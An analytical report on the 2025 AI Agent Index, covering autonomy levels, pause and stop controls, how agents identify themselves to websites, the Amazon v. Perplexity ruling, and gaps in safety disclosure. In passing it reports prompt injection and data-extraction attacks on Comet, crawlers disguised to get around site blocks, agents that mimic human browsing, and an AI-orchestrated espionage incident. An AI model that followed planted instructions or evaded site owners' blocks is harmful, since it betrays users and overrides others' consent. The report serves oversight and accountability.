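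The 2024 edition did not make this distinction. Casper and colleagues wrote "None" or "Unknown" when no information was available, so a "None" in that edition is not a confirmed absence.

### How good are the checks?

A second author reviewed the annotations and found discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 fields (2.7%), which the team resolved through discussion. That rate is low. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a study of what language-technology papers report about their human annotators, pairs of human coders gave exactly the same answer 79.2% of the time, while the equivalent figure for the Index would be 97.3%.

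The difference probably comes more from procedure than from skill. Staufer and colleagues describe a review of existing annotations, and a reviewer who already has a plausible answer and its source is likely to accept it. Two people who start from blank fields have more chances to disagree. Many of the Index's fields, such as the product's name and website, are also easy to agree on. The discrepancy rate could be much higher in the difficult fields than overall. If all 37 discrepancies were in the safety group, the rate there would be 15%.

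The low rate suggests that the authors understood their fields in the same way and that few annotations looked wrong to a second expert. It is much weaker evidence that the entries are correct, because two people who search the same public pages can overlook the same document and agree on "None found". *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) shows how much agreement depends on shared evidence. The study used language models to rate the engineering quality of 30 publicly available agents. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of 30 ratings stayed the same, but only 11 of 22 did when the researchers changed the evidence.

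The Index team next looked for evidence it had missed. For each field of each agent, the team gave the existing annotation, the field's definition and a list of known sources to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model with web search. The model searched for more sources, and a second request turned its findings into a revised annotation with links, a confidence rating and notes on any discrepancies. An annotator then compared the two versions and checked the sources before changing anything.

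GPT-5.2 saw the human answer before it searched, which may have made it more likely to agree. Its instructions also directed it to developers' own material, such as product documentation, press releases and trust centres, so it was unlikely to find the complaints about heavy crawling that appear in the Claude Code entry. Staufer and colleagues do not report how many annotations they changed after this check, so the check's value is hard to judge.

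On 12 December 2025, the team sent each company a link to its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January 2026. Only 23% responded in any form, and the team received substantive comments on 4 of the 30 agents. For the other 26, the lack of substantive comments could mean that the company found nothing wrong, or that nobody dealt with the email, which arrived shortly before Christmas. The team promised to keep the correspondence confidential and does not name the companies that commented, so readers cannot tell which entries received substantive comments.

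The response rate was 36% for the 2024 edition and lower for the 2025 edition. Staufer and colleagues attribute the fall to the academic groups in the 2024 edition, which replied more often than companies. The numbers are consistent with this. If the 2024 rate was per system, 36% of 67 systems is about 24 replies. If companies had replied at the 2025 rate, they would have sent about 11 of these, leaving 13 for the 18 academic systems. That rate is high but believable, so the fall is not good evidence that companies became less cooperative.

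### Documented, not tested

Even a perfectly checked entry records only what someone has published or what a user can see in the product. The researchers ran no experiments, such as sending each agent to a website to see how it identified itself. For open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code. According to the Claude Code entry, the user can pause or stop the agent at any time. A buyer can learn from this that the control exists, but the team does not report testing what happens to the files when a user pauses or stops the agent halfway through a long task.

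Naik and colleagues build this distinction into their ratings, which run from 0 to 7 "stripes". They grade evidence on a scale from documentation to independent testing, and an agent cannot earn more than two stripes without evidence of its safety behaviour from actual runs. Their first trial used only code and documentation, so none of the 30 agents could earn more than two, however good its engineering. The Index does not grade evidence this way. A tested safeguard and an advertised one can look the same in an entry, and readers have to follow the link to tell which it is.

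There are practical reasons to leave out testing. A team of seven can read the documents for 30 products, but testing the products properly would require paid accounts, realistic business data for the 13 enterprise products, and new tests after major updates. Without testing, though, the Index can show whether a developer has described a safeguard but not whether it works.

### Comparing the two editions

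The second edition of the AI Agent Index keeps nine of the 2024 edition's 33 fields unchanged and drops eight. It also has 16 fields made by changing, splitting or merging earlier ones, and 16 new ones. More than three-quarters of its descriptive fields are therefore new or changed. These figures leave out the four inclusion criteria.

Some of the changes affect what is recorded about safety. The older edition, by Casper and colleagues, had separate fields for who carried out external testing, what access the testers had and what they concluded. The 2025 edition has a single field for all third-party testing. It also drops the separate fields for development costs and restrictions on customers. The older edition had no field for autonomy level, and Casper and colleagues deliberately left out real-world safety incidents, which the 2025 edition includes.

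A reliable comparison over time would require filling in the same fields for the same products at both dates. This should be possible for products that existed at the end of 2024, because both teams linked to archived copies of their web sources. A researcher could apply the 2025 definitions to the older pages, but some pages would be missing because the first team had no reason to save material on subjects it did not cover.

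### Keeping entries current

The Index describes Claude Code as it was on 31 December 2025. By October 2026, Amplifying's *Claude Code*, a page on a site that ranks 40 command-line agents, covered version 2.1.287, which lets plugins alter the agent's behaviour more deeply than before. That change could affect an entry's fields on tools, permissions and guardrails. But more frequent updates would not solve every problem. Amplifying gives no GitHub star count for Claude Code on the grounds that it has no public repository, while the Index records 50,700 stars. The two catalogues seem to differ on which GitHub page, if any, counts as the agent's repository.

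The Index team accepts corrections through an online form, but this works only if someone notices a change and reports it. Checking all 1,350 fields once a month would mean 16,200 checks a year, many of them involving several documents. Facts such as the place of incorporation rarely change, so it makes sense to check prices, base models and permissions more often, but the work is still considerable. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that an edition scoring only 13 companies took a year, partly because of long exchanges with them.

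Language models could greatly reduce the cost of researching an entry. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) describes an automated system that collected and scored the public documentation of 50 AI models for less than $3 in total. But the scores came from agreement among language models, and Naik and colleagues warn that agreement between models of the same family cannot replace agreement with human raters.

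The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) used a language model to write model cards, short standard descriptions of AI models, for 48 models. Over half of the cards were fully correct, and most of the remaining errors were minor. This is good enough for a first draft, but readers of a published catalogue would have no way of knowing which entries contained the errors. The cards also scored about 0.9 on average for semantic similarity, so a text can be very close to the right one and still get a fact wrong.

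Models do better when they answer fixed questions about a document they already have. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, one model reached 74.8% exact agreement, compared with 79.2% between human coders. The model scored slightly higher on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement (0.602 against 0.585). At that level, a model could do much of the routine reading, with people checking the doubtful answers.

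Finding the right document is a separate problem. Wan and colleagues found that using AI agents for this task helped them learn more about companies' practices, but they still reviewed every item by hand. Naik and colleagues could not rate 12 of their 30 agents because the models lacked the necessary files. An automated Index could easily fail in the same way without anyone noticing, because a model that misses the relevant page may report that no information exists.

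Automation looks most useful for maintaining fields that already have a source. A simple program could compare each archived page with the live one and alert the team to changes. A language model could then suggest new wording with an exact quotation. Another program could confirm that the quotation appears on the page, a check that Naik and colleagues already use. People would still decide autonomy levels and whether a test of a base model counts.

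Fields marked "None found" would be much harder to maintain because they have no source page to watch. A program also couldn't rely on finding a standard heading. *AI Transparency Atlas* counted 947 different section names in the documentation of five leading models and 100 others, with usage information alone appearing under 97 of them.

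## What do the catalogued agents do, and who can stop them?

Staufer and colleagues divide the 30 products in the 2025 edition into three types by how people operate them. Their findings describe the products as of 31 December 2025.

| Type | Products | What a typical product reads | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat application with tools | 12 | The user's messages, web pages and, for coding agents, files | Files, code and, in some products, websites |
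| Browser agent | 5 | Whatever is on the web page or device screen | Anything it can click on or type into |
| Enterprise platform | 13 | Business records, and events such as a new email | Records in connected business software |

Products of the same type can differ greatly in what they can access. ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code both count as chat applications. ChatGPT Agent works in a browser and a terminal on a computer that OpenAI hosts, so a mistake there does not directly affect the user's own files. Claude Code is one of the Index's four command-line agents, which edit files and run commands. The browser type also includes agents that operate a phone or a desktop computer.

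Eight of the 13 enterprise platforms connect to customer databases and update records there. HubSpot's Breeze agents mostly stay inside a company's own databases and tools. Staufer and colleagues describe this as a natural sandbox that limits the effect on outsiders. The company itself gets less protection, because its customer records are inside the sandbox with the agents.

An entry's list of possible actions is best read as a minimum. Twenty of the 30 products, including 12 of the enterprise platforms, support the Model Context Protocol, which lets customers connect them to tools the developer did not supply.

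### Who makes them, and from what

The Index includes 21 American products and five from companies incorporated in China. The other four come from SAP and n8n in Germany, Opera in Norway, and the company behind Manus, which is incorporated in the Cayman Islands.

The finding that almost all the products rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models may be slightly overstated. Staufer and colleagues also say that Chinese developers run their own models, and if the five Chinese products use only those, at most 25 of the 30 products depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make ten of those 25. The developers of the other 15 mostly depend on suppliers that also sell agents.

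This dependence means a price rise, an outage or a decline in one model's safety could affect many products at once. Nine enterprise platforms let customers choose among models from different companies, which makes switching easier. Customers who switch would still need to check how the agent behaves with the new model.

Seven developers publish the code of their agent's framework, which is the software around the model. They are Alibaba, Browser Use, ByteDance, Google (for Gemini CLI), n8n, OpenAI (for Codex) and Writer. Outsiders can read that code to see, for example, when the software asks for permission, but it doesn't show how the model will respond to a particular request.

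### Autonomy by type

Staufer and colleagues rate agents' autonomy on a scale from L1, where the user directs the work, to L5, where the user only observes. Turn-based chat assistants such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message, have the lowest ratings, at L1 to L3. Claude Code, one of the 12 chat products, reaches L4, and "deep research" functions within chat assistants range from L3 to L5.

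The researchers place browser agents at L4 to L5 because users have little opportunity to steer them during a task. The evidence for rating the whole category this way is thin. They name Comet and Browser Use as examples, but the AI Agent Index's home page lists Browser Use as an enterprise product. Two of the five browser agents on that page, ChatGPT Atlas and Opera Neon, offer a "watch mode" in which the user oversees critical actions live. The researchers also could not determine Comet's exact level because they never saw it ask for approval.

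Enterprise platforms have separate ratings for design and operation. An employee sets up the agent, often by arranging triggers and actions on a visual canvas, with some help from the software (L1 to L2). Once the agent is live, a new email or a database change can start it, and it may run at L3 to L5 without anyone taking part. Staufer and colleagues list six platforms that work this way: Glean, Gemini Enterprise, IBM watsonx, Microsoft Copilot Studio, n8n and OpenAI AgentKit. The list is probably incomplete, because in their case study they also rate Breeze at L5 when it runs on automatic triggers.

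Employees still exercise judgement over such a product, but they may do so months before the agent acts. Someone who lets an agent answer every complaint about a late delivery has to foresee the unusual complaints too.

A single product can also move between levels during one task. The AI Agent Index lists *ChatGPT Agent* at L2 to L4. Suppose a user asks the agent to order a birthday present. The user can take over the browser, pick a colour and hand control back (L2), or the agent can ask which of two shops the user prefers (L3). If the user does not reply, the agent can in some cases carry on (L4), although it still needs the user at checkout. The same chat window also answers ordinary questions, and Staufer and colleagues warn that people may not anticipate which requests will lead to real-world actions.

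### Approving, watching and stopping

Developers give users three main ways to control an agent: approving steps in advance, watching the work, and stopping it.

Approval rules vary by type of product. Three command-line agents require the user's approval before sensitive operations such as editing a file or running a command. Four browser agents require it only before high-risk steps such as signing in or paying. Requiring approval less often is more convenient, but it relies on the developer to know which steps are risky. A browser agent that requires approval for payments might still send an embarrassing message without it.

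Ten of the 30 products show the agent's reasoning and a detailed trace of its actions, and six show only summarised reasoning. For many enterprise platforms, the researchers could not tell from public information whether a customer can monitor individual runs. This is a serious gap for agents that start work on their own, because a trace may be the customer's only way to find out what happened.

Twenty products have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four others can run autonomously but have no documented stop option: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. It may still be possible to stop these four, but a customer should ask how before connecting one to anything important.

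On some enterprise platforms, the only options are to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment. A company with one faulty refund agent would have to switch off its working agents as well, so it might hesitate.

Being able to stop an agent is also different from being able to correct it. Staufer and colleagues write that Comet gives users no means of involvement while it works, but according to its entry in the AI Agent Index, the user can pause or stop it at any time and see a full trace. Both statements can be true if "involvement" means steering. In that case, a user who notices Comet choosing the wrong shoe size can stop the order but has little chance to correct the size and let the agent continue. Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, such as sending an email.

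### How agents present themselves to others

People who receive an agent's messages or own websites it visits have none of these controls. They can refuse to deal with it, but only if they know it is an agent.

For 21 of the 30 products, the researchers found no documentation that the product tells users or third parties by default that they are dealing with AI. Enterprise platforms generally leave disclosure to the business that deploys the agent. That business knows the setting best, but it may not realize it is responsible for disclosure, or may prefer customers to think they are talking to a member of staff. Only three products support watermarks, which are hidden marks that identify media as AI-generated.

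Seven products publish stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges, which websites can check against incoming requests. Six use strings like Chrome's and connect from residential or local addresses. The University of Cambridge described these six as using code and addresses "designed to mimic human browsing behaviour".

That description fits Browser Use better than Comet. Comet is a browser on the user's own computer, so its requests would come from a home IP address even if Perplexity weren't trying to disguise them. Browser Use's developer advertises that the agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

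Websites can sometimes identify an agent even when it looks like Chrome. ChatGPT Agent can send a Chrome-like user-agent string, but it also cryptographically signs every request, so a website can verify where the request came from. It is the only product in the Index that signs its requests this way. A site that checks only the user-agent string could still mistake it for a person.

Sixteen products have no clear public statement about how they access the web, including whether they follow site owners' robots.txt rules. The developers of six products say their crawlers respect these rules. That promise may not cover an agent that opens a page at a user's request, and developers and site owners disagree about whether it should.

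### Must a user's agent obey robots.txt?

According to Staufer and colleagues, Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for someone works "just like a human assistant". Site owners wrote their robots.txt rules for crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for search engines or model training. A person who wants to compare two hotels can open both sites without consulting the file. On this view, software that opens them for that person shouldn't have to consult it either.

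The main objection is that site owners lose control over who uses their content and how. They have no relationship with the agent's developer and no way to negotiate terms, and an agent that ignores robots.txt takes away one of the few ways they had to refuse. An agent can also open far more pages than a person would for the same request, and the site pays to serve them.

Site owners also doubt that companies keep crawling separate from visits on a user's behalf. Perplexity publishes a different name for each. But Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, reported in 2025 that Perplexity also used undeclared crawlers with generic signatures to get around blocks. If that is right, the comparison with a human assistant does not justify this crawling, because it covers only visits a user requested.

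Perplexity's argument is a reasonable defence of ignoring a rule written for crawlers when a user has requested a single page, but a much weaker defence of hiding from a site that has specifically refused agents. However, a developer that identifies its agent makes it easier to block, and may lose access to the sites its users want. Staufer and colleagues suggest lists of permitted agents and cryptographic identification as possible solutions. Both would make agents easier to recognise, but site owners would still need a reason to admit them.

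### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon and Perplexity disagreed over whether Comet could use the Amazon Store. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that it would not authorise the company's AI products to use the store, according to *Tool or Intruder?* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray's account of the case. Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant.

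Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. The dispute is about Comet entering customers' password-protected accounts at their request, not about robots.txt as such. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that in the first ruling, on 9 March 2026, the district court granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary ban while the case is pending. It did so because it found that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission whether or not the customers had given theirs. The appeal court paused the ban about a week later.

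On appeal, Perplexity argued that Amazon wanted to stifle competition with its own AI tools and "bombard" shoppers with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). Amazon called Comet's conduct "a textbook violation" of the law (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*).

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction against Perplexity on 4 August 2026. It held that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that no federal appeals court had previously ruled on how the hacking law applies to AI agents.

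In a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the court explains that the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate Amazon's site. It concluded that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". The Index gives the same product its highest autonomy range, L4 to L5, but that rating concerns how much the user takes part once a task has begun, while the court was deciding who enters Amazon's computers.

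As of August 2026, the hacking law does not stop Comet from shopping on Amazon, but the ruling is preliminary and Amazon's suit has not been finally decided. Retail Insight Network reports that the judges limited their decision to the facts before them and set no broader principles for agents. The reasoning may not apply to ChatGPT Agent, which browses from OpenAI's computers, or to an enterprise agent that starts work when a database changes rather than when a user asks.

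### How much autonomy do people use?

An autonomy rating describes how much autonomy a product allows, but people may use much less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides unusually detailed evidence on this from Claude Code sessions and from requests that other companies' software sends to Anthropic's models.

Claude Code's range in the Index extends to L4, but most of its turns are short. A turn runs from when it starts working to when it stops, and the median lasted about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns grew much longer, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. That figure fell somewhat from mid-January, during a period when the number of users doubled.

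People also change how they supervise the agent as they gain experience:

| Measure | Newer users | More experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with every action approved automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each step and instead watching for problems. That is plausible, since someone who has not already approved the steps has more reason to interrupt. But experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction, and the figures do not measure how closely users were watching during the 91% of turns they did not interrupt.

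On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, so frequent questions do not necessarily mean good oversight.

Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It points to its own staff's sessions, where success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. It also cites an estimate by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete about half of tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code are far shorter, but the two figures are not directly comparable, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR's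 figure is the time a person would need, while Anthropic's is the time the software ran.

Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls made by other companies' agents. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of them, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People appeared to be involved less often in highly complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest ones (87%).

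These figures probably overstate human control. A Claude model classified the calls, and Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes labelled a person as involved when no one was. Some of the riskiest actions may have been tests, and some agents may have had human checks that Anthropic could not see.

Anthropic uses the results to argue against laws that would require a person to approve every action, saying they would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the evidence partly supports it, since experienced users often turn such approvals off. The argument is strongest for software engineering, which accounted for about half of the tool calls, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works. A mistake in a legal or medical document may be much harder to notice in time to stop the agent.

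A later Anthropic study extends the evidence on Claude Code to April 2026, using about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people. Anthropic cannot measure how long enterprise agents run before a person steps in, because it cannot reliably link separate requests from a customer's software into one session.

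## What do developers publish about safety?

Developers of AI agents publish much more about what their products do than about how safe they are. For the 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for public information on eight safety subjects for each of 30 products, as of 31 December 2025. They found nothing for 135 of these 240 fields (56%), while only 92 of the Index's other 1,110 fields (8%) were empty.

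The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the other fields include each product's name, website and category, which would almost never be empty. Gaps are also common in the fields on how agents deal with websites and outsiders, so safety isn't the only subject that developers leave out.

| Safety field | What it records | Products with something documented |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails | Measures against harmful actions | 21 |
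| Sandboxing | Isolation from the rest of a computer or network | 9 |
| Risks evaluated | The dangers the developer tested for | No total given |
| Internal safety results | What the developer's own tests found | 5 |
| Third-party testing | Tests of the agent by another body | 3 |
| Benchmarks | Scores on standard tests of capability | 9 |
| Bug bounty | A reward or reporting route for people who find flaws | 18 |
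| Known incidents | Safety problems reported in 2025 | 8 |

Developers most often fill in the fields for guardrails and bug bounties, which don't require any test results. But they disclose no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 products, and the researchers found no information on third-party testing for 23. This leaves 48 of the 60 fields for test results (80%) empty. For a buyer who wants evidence that an agent behaves safely, the 80% figure is more useful than the 56% figure.

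Three products have documented third-party tests, 23 have no information about such testing, and the other four fit neither group. The entries for those four probably mention something short of an outside test of the agent itself. Claude Code is one of the four, and its entry cites benchmark results for its base model.

A safety feature listed in a catalogue may not be switched on. The developers of seven of the 13 enterprise platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up, but no sandboxing. Zapier, Salesforce and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer guardrails as optional modules and publish little about built-in protections, so a business that doesn't add the modules may not know what protection it has. Consumer products more often have guardrails built in. Eight limit what the agent's tools can do, and seven have defences against prompt injection. But Claude Code users have to turn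 on its command sandbox themselves.

The products differ greatly, and only Claude Code has information in all eight fields. Its guardrails field lists training to refuse malicious instructions, classifiers that scan outside content for planted commands, adjustable permissions, blocked websites and confirmation before purchases. Some of these seem better suited to a browser agent than to a programming tool, so the field may include safeguards from other Anthropic products.

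Manus and Moonshot AI's Kimi OK Computer each have information in only one field. Staufer and colleagues list Manus among the eight products with known incidents or reported security concerns, so its one filled field must be the incident field. They found no other safety information about Manus.

### Differences between types of product

Enterprise platforms have the largest share of empty safety fields, and chat applications have the smallest. Press reports in February 2026 instead put browser agents first at 64%, followed by enterprise agents at 63% and chat agents at 43%. These figures probably came from the University of Cambridge's announcement of the study, and they match a caption in the preprint by Staufer and colleagues.

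That caption has two labels swapped. It lists 67 of 104 fields as empty for browser agents, but five browser agents with eight fields each have only 40 fields. The 104 fields belong to the 13 enterprise platforms.

| Type | Preprint, with labels corrected | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise platforms | 67 of 104 (64%) | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 25 of 40 (63%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
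| Chat applications | 41 of 96 (43%) | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Browser agents did not become noticeably more transparent between February and the conference in June. About two percentage points of the apparent fall from 64% to 60% come from the labels, and the rest from a single field. The difference between browser agents and enterprise platforms is also too small to mean much, given how few browser agents there are.

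The lower figure for chat applications seems more reliable, but it may be due more to the companies that make them than to the type of product. Staufer and colleagues found the most consistent and extensive safety reporting at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. The first three make seven of the 12 chat applications, but only one of the five browser agents and two of the 13 enterprise platforms. A company that already writes safety reports might document a browser agent as thoroughly as its chat products.

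### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze

Staufer and colleagues compare three products in detail, one of each type, chosen for public interest. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent has the most safety documentation of the three. OpenAI publishes a system card for the agent itself, covering subjects from jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules) to cyberattacks. OpenAI also documents how it contains the agent, including limits on the terminal's network access. Customers can therefore see which tests OpenAI chose, even if they disagree with the choice.

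The researchers found no safety tests of Comet, no outside testing and no benchmark results. Perplexity has published research on how to reduce prompt injection, but it hasn't documented how it tests Comet's safety or the results. Much of the public evidence on Comet's safety therefore comes from outside researchers who found ways to attack it. In 2025, besides the prompt injection flaw that Brave found, they showed that a specially written web address could extract data from services the user had connected.

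HubSpot publishes plenty of documentation for its Breeze agents, but most of it is not about safety. HubSpot lists compliance with SOC 2, the GDPR and HIPAA (the American health privacy law). It uses a set of safety tools called PurpleLlama as a protective layer around the model, and it restricts agents through tool permissions and user roles rather than by filtering content. The security company PacketLabs carried out a penetration test, in which testers try to break into a system, but HubSpot does not publish the method or the results.

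A business considering Breeze can learn from this that HubSpot takes data security seriously, but not how often an agent updates the wrong customer record or follows an instruction hidden in an email. A penetration test might cover hidden instructions, but outsiders cannot tell without the report. It probably would not cover updates to the wrong record, because an agent can make that mistake without anyone breaking in.

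Of the three products, ChatGPT Agent has the most safety documentation and the lowest autonomy range, which ends at L4, while Comet and Breeze can both reach L5. Three products chosen for public interest can't establish a general pattern, but it is worrying that the more autonomous products have less safety documentation, because customers depend more on testing done beforehand when nobody approves each step.

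### Does the 56% hold up?

Two of the eight safety fields, incidents and benchmarks, are poor measures of what developers disclose about safety. An empty incident field may mean that the product had no incidents. A filled one is hardly to the developer's credit, particularly if outside researchers reported the incident, as they did for Comet. A benchmark score for booking flights or fixing code shows how well an agent works, but an agent can score highly and still obey every instruction it finds on a web page.

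Removing both fields slightly lowers the share of empty safety fields, but more than half are still empty. Eight products have a known incident and nine report benchmarks, so at most 22 incident fields and 21 benchmark fields are empty. Subtracting all 43 from the 135 empty fields leaves at least 92 of the remaining 180 fields empty, or 51%.

The true number of empty fields may well be higher than the 135 that Staufer and colleagues report, because their counts for individual fields don't fit that total. If every product without a documented item has an empty field, there are 137 empty fields before counting those for risks evaluated. Counting the third-party testing field as empty only for the 23 products that the researchers marked as having no information lowers this to 133. That would leave only two empty fields for risks evaluated, so 28 of the 30 products would need to have documentation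 of the risks their developers tested for. This is hard to believe, because the same researchers found that most products have no information on safety evaluation and that system cards from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cover only seven.

The total and the individual counts probably follow different rules. For example, a sandboxing field might contain a note that an agent runs on the user's own computer, which fills the field but doesn't document any sandboxing. If only real documentation counted, and only the seven products with system cards had documented risk evaluations, 160 of 240 fields (67%) would lack useful information, or 117 of 180 (65%) without incidents and benchmarks. Staufer and colleagues publish all their annotations as a data file, so anyone can recount the fields under either rule to get an exact figure.

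In the incident field, the preprint lists five products with known incidents or security concerns, and the conference version adds Claude Code, Manus and ServiceNow's AI Agents. The field covers only 2025, so the additions don't reflect new failures in early 2026. The preprint already mentions an AI-orchestrated espionage campaign in its sample entry for Claude Code, but doesn't include the product in its count of five.

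According to both versions, documented incidents are concentrated in browser agents. With the longer list, this is true only as a rate. Two of the five browser agents have a known incident, compared with three of the 12 chat applications and three of the 13 enterprise platforms. Browser agents may still be more exposed, since they read pages written by strangers, but with only five of them, one more or one fewer incident would change their rate a lot. Security researchers also tend to examine well-known products, so an obscure agent can have no known incidents because nobody has tried to attack it.

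### Which agents have their own system card?

Staufer and colleagues report that four systems have agent-specific system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This count requires careful interpretation.

Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a Google model for operating a computer, is not one of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index. The Google entries on the index's home page are Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise. The researchers may have credited the model through one of these products, but they don't explain how.

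Claude Code is also a doubtful case, because its entry cites only the card for Claude Opus 4.5. That card contains some relevant tests but is not a report on Claude Code.

Staufer and colleagues give a lower number in their case study of ChatGPT Agent, which they describe as one of only two systems with a dedicated agent-specific card, alongside Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They may be distinguishing between a card devoted to one agent and a card for a model that includes some agentic tests. Codex appears only in the longer list, and they don't say which kind of card it has.

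ChatGPT Agent is the only one of the 30 products with its own card on the strictest reading, and one of four on the most generous. At least 26 products have none either way, so the researchers' broad conclusion does not depend on which count is right.

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page reports that only four of the 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" disclose any agentic safety evaluations. That is 31%, compared with 13% when the same four systems are counted against all 30 agents. The page names the four but doesn't define a frontier level. It also doesn't list the 13, so readers can't check whether the most autonomous agents are better documented than the rest.

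### Chinese and American products

The Index also records, outside its eight safety fields, whether a product's developer has a general safety framework and which outside standards it claims to meet. A safety framework is a company's policy on how it will assess and limit risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Staufer and colleagues report large differences by country. Of the 21 American products, 76% have some documentation of a framework and 95% list compliance standards. Of the five products from companies incorporated in China, only Z.ai's AutoGLM has both, and the other four have neither.

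A chart in the same paper gives the share of Chinese products with framework documentation as 40%, which would be two products, but the text is probably right. According to the text, ten of the 30 products have no framework documentation, which leaves 20 that do. The chart's percentages account for 16 American products and three from other countries, so only one of the 20 can be Chinese.

Language is not a convincing explanation for this gap, because two native Chinese speakers checked the coverage of safety frameworks, including any published only in Mandarin. They could still have missed something.

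The type of product is a better explanation, at least for standards. None of the five Chinese products is an enterprise platform, and business customers are the most likely to ask for a security certificate. Some of the standards are also American, including SOC 2, which a US accountants' body created, and FedRAMP, which is for companies that supply online services to the US government. A Chinese company that makes an agent for operating phones has little reason to apply for either. Neither point explains the missing safety frameworks, which any developer could publish.

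Because the Index includes only five Chinese products, one new document would move the Chinese share by 20 percentage points. Staufer and colleagues also caution that Chinese developers may comply with standards without documenting it publicly. The figures support the claim that these five developers publish less about safety than the American developers in the Index, but do not show that Chinese agents are less safe.

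### Did disclosure improve after 2024?

Both editions of the Index looked for safety policies, internal safety tests and outside tests, so it is tempting to compare them. Casper and colleagues give these figures for 67 systems at the end of 2024:

| Publicly documented | 2024 edition (67 systems) | 2025 edition (30 products) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy or framework | 13 (19.4%) | 15 (50%) |
| Internal safety evaluations | 5 (7.5%) | 5 (17%) |
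| External safety evaluations | 6 (9%) | 3 (10%) |

Between the two editions, disclosure improved as a share of systems but not in number. The share with internal evaluations more than doubled, but the number stayed at five. The share with external evaluations rose slightly, while the number halved.

Much of the change between editions comes from the choice of systems. The 2024 edition included 18 academic projects, and university groups that release research prototypes rarely have a corporate safety policy. If none of the documents came from academics, the 2024 shares for the 49 company systems would be 27% for policies, 10% for internal evaluations and 12% for external ones. The increase in internal evaluations would then be much smaller, and the share with external evaluations would fall slightly instead of rising slightly. The 2025 edition also favoured large companies, which publish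 more of these documents.

The questions also changed. In 2024, the researchers asked whether developers had conducted safety evaluations and what the results were. For 2025, tests of a base model alone did not normally count. A developer that published the same model tests in both years could therefore count in the first edition but not in the second.

In Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI agents* (2026), Leon Staufer nevertheless says that the past year's releases brought agents that are much more autonomous, "but we don't see more information on the safety of these systems". He spent months reading these companies' documents and may well be right, but the totals of the two editions can't confirm it. Taken at face value, they suggest the opposite, since all three percentages rose, though the one for external evaluations barely did.

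### Is it safety-washing?

Safety-washing means talking about safety to look more responsible than the evidence justifies. Staufer and colleagues write that the pattern in the Index suggests "a weaker form" of it, in which companies keep their safety frameworks general and choose which evidence on risk to disclose.

Fifteen products refer to a safety framework, but only five disclose internal safety results, so at least ten refer to a framework without publishing such results. Nine report capability benchmarks, often without comparable safety tests. A company that publishes capability scores has shown that it can test its agent, so it is reasonable to ask why it publishes nothing similar on safety.

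The gap between capability results and safety results is smaller than it appears from the overall figures, because twenty-one products have no published benchmarks either. Most developers describe their agents at length but publish few test results of any kind, which looks more like ordinary marketing than an effort to hide safety problems.

The charge of safety-washing also fits some companies better than others. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic make ten of the 30 products. If all ten refer to their makers' frameworks, as seems likely, only five products from other developers do. The Index covers 22 developers, so at most eight of them (36%) would have a framework. Staufer and colleagues report half because they count products. These three companies are among those that publish the most evidence. A company with a detailed framework and a system card may still disclose selectively, but it is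 a poor example of a company that talks about safety and publishes nothing. Many of the others have neither a framework nor results, and the charge doesn't apply to a company that makes no claims about safety.

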